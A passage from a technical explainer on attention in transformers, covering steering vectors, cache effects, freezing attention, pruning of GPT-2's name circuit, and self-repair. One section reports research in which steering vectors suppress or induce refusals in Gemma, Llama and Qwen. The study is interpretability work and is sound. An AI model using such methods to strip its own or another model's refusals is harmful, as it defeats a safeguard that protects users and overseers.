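Neither experiment isolates the cache as the cause. With a plain system prompt and no steering, Qwen3-8B also declined from 91% to 71% over the 20 turns, so long conversations are difficult even without steering. One test would be to recompute the cache without steering after each turn while keeping the text the same. If the repetition stopped, the stored states would be responsible. If it continued, the repetitive text itself or the steering of new tokens would be more likely causes.

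Some steering methods depend on stored states, so these states are not necessarily harmful. PrOSV, which disturbed attention less in the cake example, steers only a few prompt tokens. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* attributes its effect mainly to the resulting change in the cache. On Qwen2.5-32B, PrOSV remained effective in contexts of about 1,000 tokens. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the cache directly, once, and describes this as more stable than steering at every step. Both methods leave a fixed change that later tokens can attend to, whereas continuous steering adds another altered key and value with each generated token.

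## Experiments in which behaviour changes and attention does not

Query steering can affect a head's output only by changing its attention weights. Other interventions bypass the heads or change what they copy. These may change attention maps little or not at all, even when they change the model's behaviour a lot.

### A constant added to every value

Suppose an intervention adds the same vector $u$ to every value that a head reads. The weights in each row sum to 1, so the head's weighted sum increases by exactly $u$:

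$$\sum_j a_{ij}(v_j + u) = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j + u\sum_j a_{ij} = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j + u$$

In the first "red car" example, the values were 0, 4 and 2, and the weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 gave an output of 1.16. Adding 3 to each value gives 3, 7 and 5, and the output becomes 4.16. With the other set of weights, 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, the output also rises by 3, from 2.73 to 5.73. Adding 3 to every value leaves the weights unchanged and raises the output by 3 whatever the weights are.

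*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky et al., 2026) applies this to steering. If a steering vector $s$ in the residual stream feeds into the values at every position, then $u = sW_V$, and the head adds $sW_{OV}$ to the residual stream regardless of where it attends.

This matters most for idle heads. The no-op head described earlier gives 0.90 of its attention to a start token with a value near zero, so it writes very little. If the intervention adds $u$ to the value at every position, including the start token, the head writes all of $u$, although it still gives the start token 0.90 of its attention. If the intervention skips the start token, the head writes only $0.10u$. In general, the amount of $u$ a head writes is proportional to its total attention on the steered positions, and it is independent of the attention pattern only when the intervention covers every position.

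### What normalisation changes

Sinii and colleagues point out that their derivation ignores the layer normalisation that comes before attention. Many current models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides each position's vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. *What Drives Representation Steering?* includes this step. Let $h_j$ be the residual stream at token $j$, $\gamma$ the learned factors, $\alpha$ the steering strength and $c_j = 1/\text{RMS}(h_j + \alpha s)$. The head's output is then

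$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, c_j\, (h_j \odot \gamma)\, W_{OV} \;+\; \alpha \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, c_j\Big)\,(s \odot \gamma)\, W_{OV}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The second term has the same direction for every token and every input, but its size now depends on the attention weights. The first term also changes, because a strong steering vector increases the RMS and so shrinks whatever was there before.

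The start token could make this dependence large, because its massive activations give it a much higher RMS than other tokens. Suppose the RMS is 50 at the start token and 1 elsewhere. A head with a sink mass of 0.90 then scales the steering term by $0.90/50 + 0.10 = 0.118$. If the sink mass falls to 0.80, the factor is 0.216. Normalisation would remove most of the added vector's effect on idle heads, but a modest fall in sink mass would nearly double the effect that remains. These numbers are invented, but one could measure RMS and sink mass in any model.

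Normalisation can also make a steering vector ineffective. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was about 21% with the vectors for layers 23 and 24, compared with 35.5% for layer 22 and 38.2% for layer 25. When they instead trained the vector just after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, most of the deficit disappeared.

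### Vectors that bypass the heads

Sinii and colleagues trained these vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and keeping the model's weights fixed.

The vector for the last layer cannot change any attention weights on a given text, because it enters the residual stream after the last attention head. Adding it still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%. The vector mainly makes "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, recovered about three quarters of the gain.

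The vector for the second-to-last layer passes through only the last layer, where Sinii and colleagues added it at different points. In Qwen, adding it after the attention heads kept more than half of the gain. Adding it to the queries or keys of any single head made little difference, but adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the rest of the gain. A new vector trained for the position directly after the heads reached 38.8%, at least as good as the 36.9% of the original vector, which passed through them.

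The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are less clear. Adding the vector after the heads kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. Sinii and colleagues suggest that several heads may contribute together. Here too, a vector trained after the heads did about as well as the original (19.9% against 20.1%). A vector can therefore produce this much improvement without acting through the last layer's attention, but the original may have worked differently, because training can find another way to improve the model when the usual one is unavailable.

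### Freezing attention while the model is steered

*What Drives Representation Steering?* is the most direct test of whether steering needs altered attention. It studies refusals in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The steering vector is the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Steering in one direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and steering in the other makes it answer requests it would normally refuse. Each direction had 100 test prompts.

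Freezing attention is simple on a fixed text but needs an extra step when the model writes its own. The procedure for each new token is:

1. Run the unsteered model on the prompt and everything written so far, and record the attention weights of every head.
2. Run the steered model on the same tokens, but replace the weights of every head with the recorded ones. The values and MLPs still respond to the steering vector.
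3. Take the most likely next token from the second run, add it to the text, and start again.

Freezing the values works in the same way, except that the recorded values replace the steered ones and the attention weights can change. Two narrower tests subtract the steering vector only where it directly enters the value calculation or the MLPs. They do not remove effects that reach those components through earlier layers.

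The table shows by how many percentage points each change reduced steering success. The first number in each pair is for steering towards refusal and the second for steering away from it.

| Removed from the steered run | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes in attention weights | 3, 6 | 11, 15 | 5, 13 | 8.83 |
| All changes in values | 57, 74 | 96, 60 | 47, 50 | 64.00 |
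| Direct effect on values | 35, 60 | 86, 38 | 17, 46 | 47.00 |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 29, 23 | 50, 76 | 60, 33 | 45.17 |

The averages are differences in the share of prompts, although the paper presents them as percentage losses in performance. Full steering changed the outcome on roughly 79% to 99% of prompts. As a share of that effect, the average loss is about 10% with attention frozen and 72% with values frozen.

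Freezing attention removes every change in the attention weights, including those that build up over many layers. It is therefore more thorough than the removals in the last two rows of the table, yet it causes the smallest loss. For values and MLPs, the fair comparison is between 47.00 and 45.17, which are nearly equal, because the 64.00 includes indirect effects and the 45.17 does not. The routes also overlap, since what an MLP writes in one layer can become part of a value in the next, so the losses needn't add up to 100.

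A second analysis in the paper supports the same conclusion, using gradients to estimate how much each connection between two components contributes to the steering effect. Almost none of the 100 most important connections in Gemma, the 1,000 in Llama or the 1,500 in Qwen lead into a head's queries or keys. Most lead into values, MLPs or the output layer. Gradients can underestimate attention's contribution, because when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, its attention pattern barely responds to small changes in its scores. The analysis averages gradients over ten steering strengths, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

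The paper also examines the heads' outputs. Each head's direct contribution varies only in size across inputs, so researchers can read it with the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the output matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. In Gemma, the contribution of one head in layer 16 consistently favoured words similar to "forbidden" for three steering vectors obtained in different ways. Applying the logit lens directly to one of those vectors gave no meaningful words. A steering vector's meaning may therefore appear only after a head's values have transformed it, and an attention map does not show that transformation.

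### What the freezing experiment leaves open

The experiment shows that refusal steering mostly doesn't need changes in attention, but it doesn't show that attention stayed the same. A vector in the residual stream affects the queries and keys as well as the values, so steering could visibly change the attention maps even if those changes contribute little to the refusal. Someone who compared only the maps might then attribute the refusal to the wrong component.

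Some of the effect also comes from the text. In step 1, the unsteered model reads what the steered model wrote, and once a reply begins with an apology, even an unsteered model is likely to continue with a refusal. The recorded attention therefore reflects the steered text. The text contributes in every row of the table, so it cannot easily explain why freezing attention causes a much smaller loss than freezing values. But it may make all the losses look smaller than they would if the test measured only the first word on which the two models disagree.

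The researchers tested one behaviour and one layer per model, and they acknowledge that some findings may be specific to refusals. A refusal usually begins within the first few words and doesn't require the model to find a particular passage. Steering a model to quote the right line from a long document could depend much more on where its attention heads attend.

### A robot model whose maps stayed similar

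The freezing experiment intervenes on attention, whereas *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares attention maps before and after a change to the hidden states of $\pi_{0.5}$. This robot-control model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know how much the model's internal representation of the next movement depends on the object it should handle. They covered the object with the image's average colour and measured how far the hidden state $h$ moved:

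$$\text{object awareness} = \frac{\|h_{\text{masked}} - h_{\text{original}}\|}{\|h_{\text{original}}\|}$$

This score rises through the early and middle layers and drops in the late ones. STAR tries to prevent the drop by blending the updates of the last third of the layers. If layer $k$ would normally add $\Delta h^k$ to the residual stream, it adds a running average instead:

$$m^k = \beta\, m^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta h^k$$

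For $\pi_{0.5}$, $\beta$ varies between 0.25 and 0.55 and is higher when the robot's arm moves steadily. The method doesn't edit the model's weights or attention patterns.

In layer 18, object awareness rose by about 55%, from 0.056 to 0.087, but part of this is a general rise in sensitivity to the image. As a control, Zhao and colleagues covered background regions or scattered pixels of about the same total area. The effect of covering the object rose only from 1.81 to 1.98 times the larger of these control effects, which implies that the control effect grew by about 42%.

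But the attention maps from layers 13, 16 and 18 looked alike with and without STAR, and in each layer the object received a similar share of the attention on the image in both cases. Layer 13 is weak evidence because it is the first layer that STAR edits, and within a single pass it computes its attention before the edit, so the comparison rests on layers 16 and 18. The object's share is a fraction of the attention on the image, so it doesn't capture attention that moves between the image and the rest of the input. Small differences can also matter in heads with a high sink mass. Freezing attention while STAR runs would show whether these differences contribute to its effect.

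Behaviour did change, but unevenly. On five sets of simulated household tasks, average success rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from the set with changed goals or target objects, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8% over 500 attempts. Success rates on the other four sets changed by at most two points, and three of them fell slightly. On a real robot, success rose from 17 to 19 out of 40, which could easily be chance.

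Zhao and colleagues also tried DTP, a method that uses attention to find distracting parts of the image and removes them. With DTP, $\pi_{0.5}$ had a success rate of 47.7%, slightly below that of the unmodified model. On a different benchmark, DTP raised the success rate of another robot model, OpenVLA, from 30.3% to 34.3%, compared with 36.0% for STAR. Using attention to choose what to remove can therefore help too, but the attention maps showed little of what STAR had changed in $\pi_{0.5}$.

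### Heads can carry an edit without changing their weights

Attention can matter to an intervention even when the attention map does not change. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give an example in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of this bit at the token where the model had written it, but left the written token as it was.

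If the model computes from the internal value, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits elsewhere in the residual stream. When the edit stayed the same but the next move changed, the answer changed to match, which rules out the edit simply pushing the model towards a particular answer.

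They then blocked individual attention connections. In the first version of the task, blocking one connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next state, removed 94% of the effect. In the second version, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and a route of four connections accounted for 69%. The edited bit therefore reaches the next step through attention. But a head can deliver a different bit with exactly the same attention weight, because the bit is part of the content it copies. Attention maps from before and after the edit could therefore look identical even when the whole effect passes through one entry.

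In the same work, Shih and colleagues warn that a steered model may not be performing the task in its usual way, even if it gives the right answer and its attention maps look normal. They tested this with function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected heads on examples of a task. The task was putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen and translating from English to Spanish in Llama. They started from prompts with scrambled examples and compared three changes at the last token of the prompt. As a reference, they replaced the states at one layer and all later layers with those from a prompt with correct examples.

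| Change at one layer | Qwen, share of reference effect | Llama, share of reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the state from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Add it at the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The natural difference is the typical distance between the states from the scrambled and correct prompts. At full strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Successful steering therefore didn't recreate the state the model normally reaches at that layer. In follow-up tests, subtracting the vector a few layers after it was added eliminated the task-specific effect, so the model doesn't seem to convert the vector quickly into a lasting representation of the task.

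The constant-value result doesn't apply to this kind of steering, because the vector is added at only one position. In later layers, each head at that position passes on the vector in proportion to the position's attention weight on itself. These results also come from only one task per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well on it.

### Why query steering gives a different result

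In the refusal experiment, steering worked nearly as well with attention frozen. Luo and colleagues found that steering damaged a model by moving its attention. The two findings are compatible because the vectors enter the model in different places. Freezing the attention of every head during query steering would, by definition, remove all of its effect, because no other part of the model receives the vector.

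A vector in the residual stream has several routes, and one of them is query steering. Leaving out normalisation, rotation for position and the usual scaling, the steered score of token $j$ is

$$\big((h_i + s)W_Q\big)\cdot\big((h_j + s)W_K\big)$$

Multiplying this out gives the original score and three new terms:

$$(h_iW_Q)\cdot(sW_K) \;+\; (sW_Q)\cdot(h_jW_K) \;+\; (sW_Q)\cdot(sW_K)$$

The first and last terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The middle term remains, and it equals the shift that query steering with $sW_Q$ would cause. In the same layer, the values receive $sW_V$, and the MLP and all later layers receive $s$. With normalisation or RoPE, the cancellation is only approximate.

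The middle term can also be used to predict how much a vector will move attention, since only the term's differences between keys matter. One can calculate these differences for each head from its weights and the keys of an unsteered run, much as SKOP does to find heads at risk. A vector built from differences between queries is more likely to have a large middle term, because it can affect behaviour only by distinguishing between keys, which a refusal vector need not do.

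Residual-stream steering doesn't always bypass attention, though, as Lin and Lee's audio experiment and the looped transformers showed. Whether it does depends on the task and the vector, as well as where the vector enters.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. The refusal experiment tested whether steering produced the intended behaviour, while Luo and colleagues mainly tested how steering affected the model's other abilities. A single vector could produce the intended behaviour through the values and damage other abilities through attention. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the residual-stream method CAA severely reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems, but they did not determine how much of this came from altered attention. Repeating that test with frozen attention would separate the two effects. If arithmetic recovered while the intended behaviour remained, the changes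 in attention would be an avoidable side effect. If arithmetic stayed poor, the damage would lie in the values and MLPs, which attention maps do not show.

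## Pruning experiments on a circuit that is already understood

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers did not know beforehand which attention weights the model needed, so they could not easily tell whether a change in those weights was damage. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a known circuit, a set of components that carry out a particular task together. Once experiments have shown that one of the circuit's heads must attend to a certain word, researchers can break the circuit on purpose and check whether an attention measure detects the damage. One of the best-studied circuits, in GPT-2 small, picks the right name to complete a sentence.

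### The indirect-object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. A simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The paper traces this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which it sorts into seven groups.

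| Group | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | Turns the Name Movers away from "John" |
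| Name Mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | Takes over when the Name Movers are missing |

They found the heads by working backwards from the output. In each test they replaced one head's output, along chosen routes only, with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They then measured the change in the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score (logit) for "Mary" as the next token minus its score for "John". In the unmodified model the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences. Other studies report lower baselines, 94.8% in the pruning study below and 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), so a pruned model's accuracy is hard to interpret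 without the baseline from the same study.

On average, the Name Movers put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The more attention one of them puts on a name, the more it raises that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). So for these heads, we know how a given attention weight affects the answer.

A Name Mover can also work correctly and still copy the wrong name. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads with the outputs those heads would have had if the two people had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16 because the Name Movers, which they had not edited, now attended to "John" and copied it.

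The circuit is a good but incomplete standard. With every other head's output replaced by its average, it reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference. A search for weak points found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The 26 heads also depend on MLPs that nobody has mapped, and GPT-2 small cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

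### Twelve pruned versions of GPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka used this circuit to test what pruning does, in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*. They made twelve pruned models by combining three choices:

- what to remove: attention heads or MLP neurons
- how to select it: by magnitude, which removes the heads with the smallest query weights or the neurons with the smallest input weights, or at random
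- how much to remove: 30%, 50% or 70%

They measured accuracy and logit difference on 300 name sentences, and perplexity on 1,000 short stories. To see how pruning had changed the circuit, they patched activations and computed each head's direct contribution to the logit difference. They also averaged several attention measures over all heads. In the table, "similarity" is the average cosine similarity between a head's attention before and after pruning.

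| Removed | Accuracy | Logit difference | Perplexity | Entropy (nats) | First-token attention | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 2.94 | 11.5 | 2.013 | 0.421 | 1.000 |
| Heads by magnitude, 30% | 51.4% | 0.20 | 23.4 | 2.707 | 0.270 | 0.795 |
| Heads by magnitude, 50% | 45.7% | −0.20 | 41.2 | 3.141 | 0.178 | 0.657 |
| Heads by magnitude, 70% | 47.9% | −0.11 | 83.8 | 3.561 | 0.098 | 0.524 |
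| Heads at random, 30% | 36.4% | −0.71 | 140.1 | 2.604 | 0.284 | 0.704 |
| Heads at random, 50% | 31.0% | −0.59 | 140.7 | 3.387 | 0.170 | 0.587 |
| Heads at random, 70% | 41.6% | −0.24 | 538 | 3.536 | 0.146 | 0.482 |
| Neurons by magnitude, 30% | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 | 2.186 | 0.386 | 0.775 |
| Neurons by magnitude, 50% | 33.7% | −1.32 | 262 | 2.340 | 0.360 | 0.706 |
| Neurons by magnitude, 70% | 42.2% | −0.69 | 18,934 | 2.407 | 0.309 | 0.625 |
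| Neurons at random, 30% | 35.6% | −0.90 | 102 | 1.638 | 0.521 | 0.894 |
| Neurons at random, 50% | 38.2% | −0.50 | 300 | 2.050 | 0.438 | 0.878 |
| Neurons at random, 70% | 47.9% | −0.04 | 1,126 | 1.478 | 0.552 | 0.819 |

### Damage that the averages show

Removing 70% of heads by magnitude raises average entropy from 2.013 to 3.561 nats and cuts first-token attention from 0.421 to 0.098. It also destroys the circuit, leaving the Name Movers, Negative Name Movers and backups contributing nothing. The model then picks the right name about half the time, as it would by guessing.

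However, much of the change in the averages comes from the removed heads, which are still included and now spread their attention evenly. Suppose that removing 70% of heads at random left the other 30% unchanged, with the usual average sink mass of 0.421. They would contribute 0.30 × 0.421 = 0.126 to the overall average, and the removed heads would add a little more. The measured value is 0.146, so most of the fall reflects the removal itself and is little evidence of any change in the surviving heads.

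The reported effective supports also don't match the definition in the appendix caption, which is the exponential of the mean entropy. For a mean entropy of 2.013, this formula gives 7.49, but the table has 11.38. For the model without 70% of its heads, the formula gives 35.2, but the table has 51.09. Every reported value is higher than the formula gives, as one would expect if Faumi and Sumanathilaka took the exponential for each head or row first and then averaged. For example, two heads with entropies of 0 and 4 have a mean entropy of 2, which gives a support of 7.4 tokens, but averaging their individual supports of 1 and 54.6 gives 27.8. The appendix doesn't say which order they used. The order makes little difference to the trend, since the support grows about 4.5-fold by their figures and 4.7-fold by the formula.

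### Damage that the averages miss

Removing 30% of neurons by magnitude raises entropy by only 0.173 nats and lowers first-token attention from 0.421 to 0.386. All 26 heads of the circuit still have their weights. Yet this model prefers the correct name in only 17.7% of sentences, the lowest accuracy of the twelve models.

The attention of individual Name Movers explains why. Head 6 in layer 9 (L9H6) gives 0.650 of its attention to the subject and 0.051 to the correct name. L9H9, the strongest Name Mover, gives them 0.600 and 0.123. Both heads still copy what they attend to, so they now write "John". The Name Movers' total contribution falls from +3.58 to −1.10. Wang and colleagues had caused the same failure by inverting the signals from the S-Inhibition heads. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of heads by magnitude instead, L9H9 remained and still attended more to the correct name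 (0.536) than to the subject (0.083).

Entropy could not have detected this, because it can be the same whether a head attends sharply to "John" or to "Mary". The averages also describe how the heads behave on longer texts rather than on the task that failed, since a name sentence has only about 15 tokens and cannot produce an effective support of 51.

The failure is even clearer in the model without a random half of its neurons. Its entropy (2.050) and first-token attention (0.438) are the closest to normal of all twelve models, but its accuracy is 38.2%. Cosine similarity does somewhat better, falling to 0.775 in the model that prefers the wrong name. It still ranks the models poorly, because removing a random 30% of heads lowers it further, to 0.704, even though the resulting model is twice as accurate as the one that prefers the wrong name.

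Perplexity misranks the same two models, at 74.6 and 140.1. Accuracy on this task reveals a systematic error, because 17.7% is far below chance when there are two names to choose from. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's argument that accuracy also hides the problem holds only for general benchmarks. The heads are intact but attend to the wrong word, which accuracy cannot show.

Heavier neuron pruning makes the model less wrong. At 70%, the heads can no longer distinguish the names well enough to favour either, so the logit difference returns towards zero. Random head pruning causes a milder reversal. It removes some of the heads that detect the repeated name but leaves some Name Movers in place, which then read from damaged states.

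### A second circuit, and the limits of the study

Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the same twelve models on another known circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. This circuit relies mostly on the MLPs. Removing 30% of neurons by magnitude cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of heads by magnitude left it at 66.1%. But average entropy rose by only 0.173 nats in the first model and by 0.694 in the second, so using it to judge damage would rank the two models in the wrong order.

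The study covers one small model with one random seed, so each random condition is a single draw. As more neurons are removed at random, the entropy falls, rises and falls again, which may be chance. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not retrain the pruned models, although people who prune for practical use often do, and retraining might restore the Name Movers' attention.

Their explanation of the reversal is also inconsistent with their description of the method. They hold that the removed neurons supplied information about names and positions that the heads need to find the right name. A sparse autoencoder trained on the unpruned model supports part of this, because its reconstruction error in layer 1 rose from 0.44 to 155.87, which shows that the early residual stream had changed drastically. But they attribute the severity of magnitude pruning to the loss of the largest neurons, after describing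 it as a method that removes the smallest. The attention weights of L9H6 and L9H9 don't depend on which description is correct.

### Removing heads that attend mostly to the start token

Averages can also change a lot when little is wrong. A model should be able to do without its idle heads, which attend almost entirely to the start token. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to pruning by measuring each head's average attention to the start token on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and removing the heads with the highest averages.

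They first removed heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with a high score hardly changed MMLU accuracy in any model. Removing one with a low score had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. They then removed many heads at once, without retraining, leaving the first and last layers intact. The table gives the results of removing 12.5% of heads. The first column of results averages eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and HumanEval tests how well a model writes short programs.

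| Model | Multiple choice | WikiText perplexity | GSM8K (arithmetic) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 7.7 → 11.2 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 |

Removing the heads barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions but hurt it on tasks where the model has to write out an answer. Qwen3-4B lost almost two thirds of its arithmetic accuracy. With 25% of heads removed, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to 20.55 and its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3% to 52.4%.

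The choice of calibration text may explain part of this. A head that is inactive on exam questions can be active on other inputs, like the head in Gemma 7B that responds only to apostrophes. Measuring start-token attention while the model solves arithmetic problems would show whether the removed heads were active there. In all three models, Sok and colleagues' rule preserved more arithmetic accuracy than either a rule based on the size of the weights or one that also uses activations. A high sink mass is therefore useful evidence that a head is dispensable, but only for the kind of text used to measure it.

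The way they removed heads also affects what an attention check shows. They set the head's part of the output matrix to zero but left its queries and keys alone, so the head still computes attention weights. Its map will look healthy, with a strong sink, although the head contributes nothing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also zeroed the queries and keys, which turned the sink into even attention.

### Entropy that rises while prediction improves

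In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) aimed to stop models from reciting their training data. They attached an on-off gate to every head and trained only the gates, with an objective that rewards switching heads off but penalises any rise in prediction error on WikiText-103. They then removed the heads whose gates had closed.

Pruning left GPT-2 XL with 471 of its 1,200 heads and improved its perplexity on a separate part of WikiText from 10.08 to 9.16. Given the first 16 tokens of a memorised passage, the full model reproduced the next 16 exactly for 5,590 passages, and the pruned model did so for 315. Pythia-2.8B kept 628 of its 1,024 heads, and its perplexity fell from 7.56 to 7.32. Removing the same number of heads at random raised perplexity to 146.8 for GPT-2 XL and 18.3 for Pythia-2.8B.

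Attention meanwhile became much more diffuse. On memorised text, average entropy per head rose from 2.08 to 3.65 nats in Pythia-2.8B and from 1.27 to 3.53 in GPT-2 XL. These increases are many times larger than the 0.173 nats in the model that preferred the wrong name, yet here prediction on the benchmark improved. The pruned models can no longer recite most of the memorised passages, as intended.

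It is less clear how much any single head changed. The first figure in each pair is an average over all heads, and the second is an average over only the heads that remain. If the removed heads had low entropy, the average would rise even if the remaining heads didn't change. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro reject this explanation because their objective doesn't use entropy. But heads with strong sinks have low entropy and are often dispensable, so the gates could still remove them more often than other heads.

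The entropy totals limit how much of the increase selection can explain. In Pythia-2.8B, the entropies of all 1,024 heads added up to 2,129.5 nats before pruning. Even if the removed heads had zero entropy, the 628 survivors would have averaged at most 2,129.5 / 628 = 3.39 nats. They now average 3.65, so their average rose by at least 0.26 nats. The same calculation for GPT-2 XL gives a rise of at least 0.29. Some of the increase is therefore real, but selection could account for most of it. Measuring the same survivors in the unpruned model would show how much is due to each.

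Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that the real part is a ripple effect, in which later heads receive altered states and attend less sharply, but they did not test this.

### Heads that change in order to compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured the Name Movers' contribution as +3.58 to a total logit difference of 2.94, so if everything else had stayed unchanged, the wrong name would have had the higher logit. Other heads had changed their behaviour and compensated for most of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

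The two Negative Name Movers account for 39% of the self-repair after the Name Movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, L10H7, over a wide range of text. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. In "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love". In the name sentences, the Name Movers predict "Mary", the right answer, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Removing the Name Movers weakens that prediction, so L10H7 attends less to "Mary" and suppresses it less.

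An attention check would correctly flag L10H7 as altered, but the change is a response to damage elsewhere, and it helps the model. An unchanged pattern would be a worse sign, because L10H7 would still suppress the correct name after the Name Movers were removed, and the model would do worse.

Self-repair isn't peculiar to this task, but outside it the effect is irregular. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced single heads' outputs with their outputs on unrelated text, across several families of models and ordinary training text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's own direct effect on it:

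$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, later components have restored 0.3. The restored amount varied widely from token to token. It was usually less than the head's contribution, but sometimes exceeded it by enough that the model did better without the head.

Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation alone. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and the last normalisation step then scales up everything that remains. This repair happens after all the attention heads, so it doesn't show up in an attention map.

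Larger models may repair themselves less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the correct name and split the effect into parts that add up exactly:

$$\text{loss at the output} = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the contribution that the removed heads used to make, $R$ is the part restored because suppressing heads suppress less, $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from $R$ and 0.51 from $B$.

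They then compared six Pythia models at the same initial loss, $D = 0.5$. The smallest (410 million parameters) repaired all of the loss, while the largest (12 billion) repaired about a quarter. The small model normally suppresses the correct name far more strongly, so it has more suppression to release. Compensating changes in attention are therefore likely to be common in GPT-2 small and less helpful in large models, at least on this task.

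Self-repair also fails when the backups depend on whatever was damaged. In the model without 30% of its neurons, the Backup Name Movers' contribution fell from +0.43 to −0.51 because they read from the same corrupted states as the Name Movers.

### Telling compensation from damage

A changed attention pattern doesn't show whether a head is compensating or malfunctioning, so telling the two apart requires another intervention. One can force the changed head in the pruned model to give the output it had in the unpruned model, then measure performance again. If performance drops, the change was helping, and if it improves, the change was part of the damage. Holding only the head's attention weights at their unpruned values tests whether the change in where it attends helped or hurt.

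*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied the first version to the name circuit. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by just 0.28. Other heads had taken over, and when the researchers also held those heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell sharply.

To find those heads, they removed each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without Name Movers, and ranked the candidates by how much their effect had grown. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. In the intact model, a backup that does nothing until it is needed can be indistinguishable from a useless head, which is a problem for anyone who chooses which heads to watch before intervening. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three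 heads whose removal did similar damage. The known backups then ranked no higher than chance, so the method detects a response to the loss of the Name Movers in particular.

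## What happens when the start-token sink is weakened or removed

Several of the pruned GPT-2 models gave the first token less attention and also performed worse, but pruning had damaged much else in them. To test whether losing the sink is itself harmful, researchers have to change the sink and as little else as possible. The results vary widely. One model stops working when its start token is missing, while another loses 52 percentage points of its start-token attention and answers slightly more questions correctly.

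### Leaving out the start token

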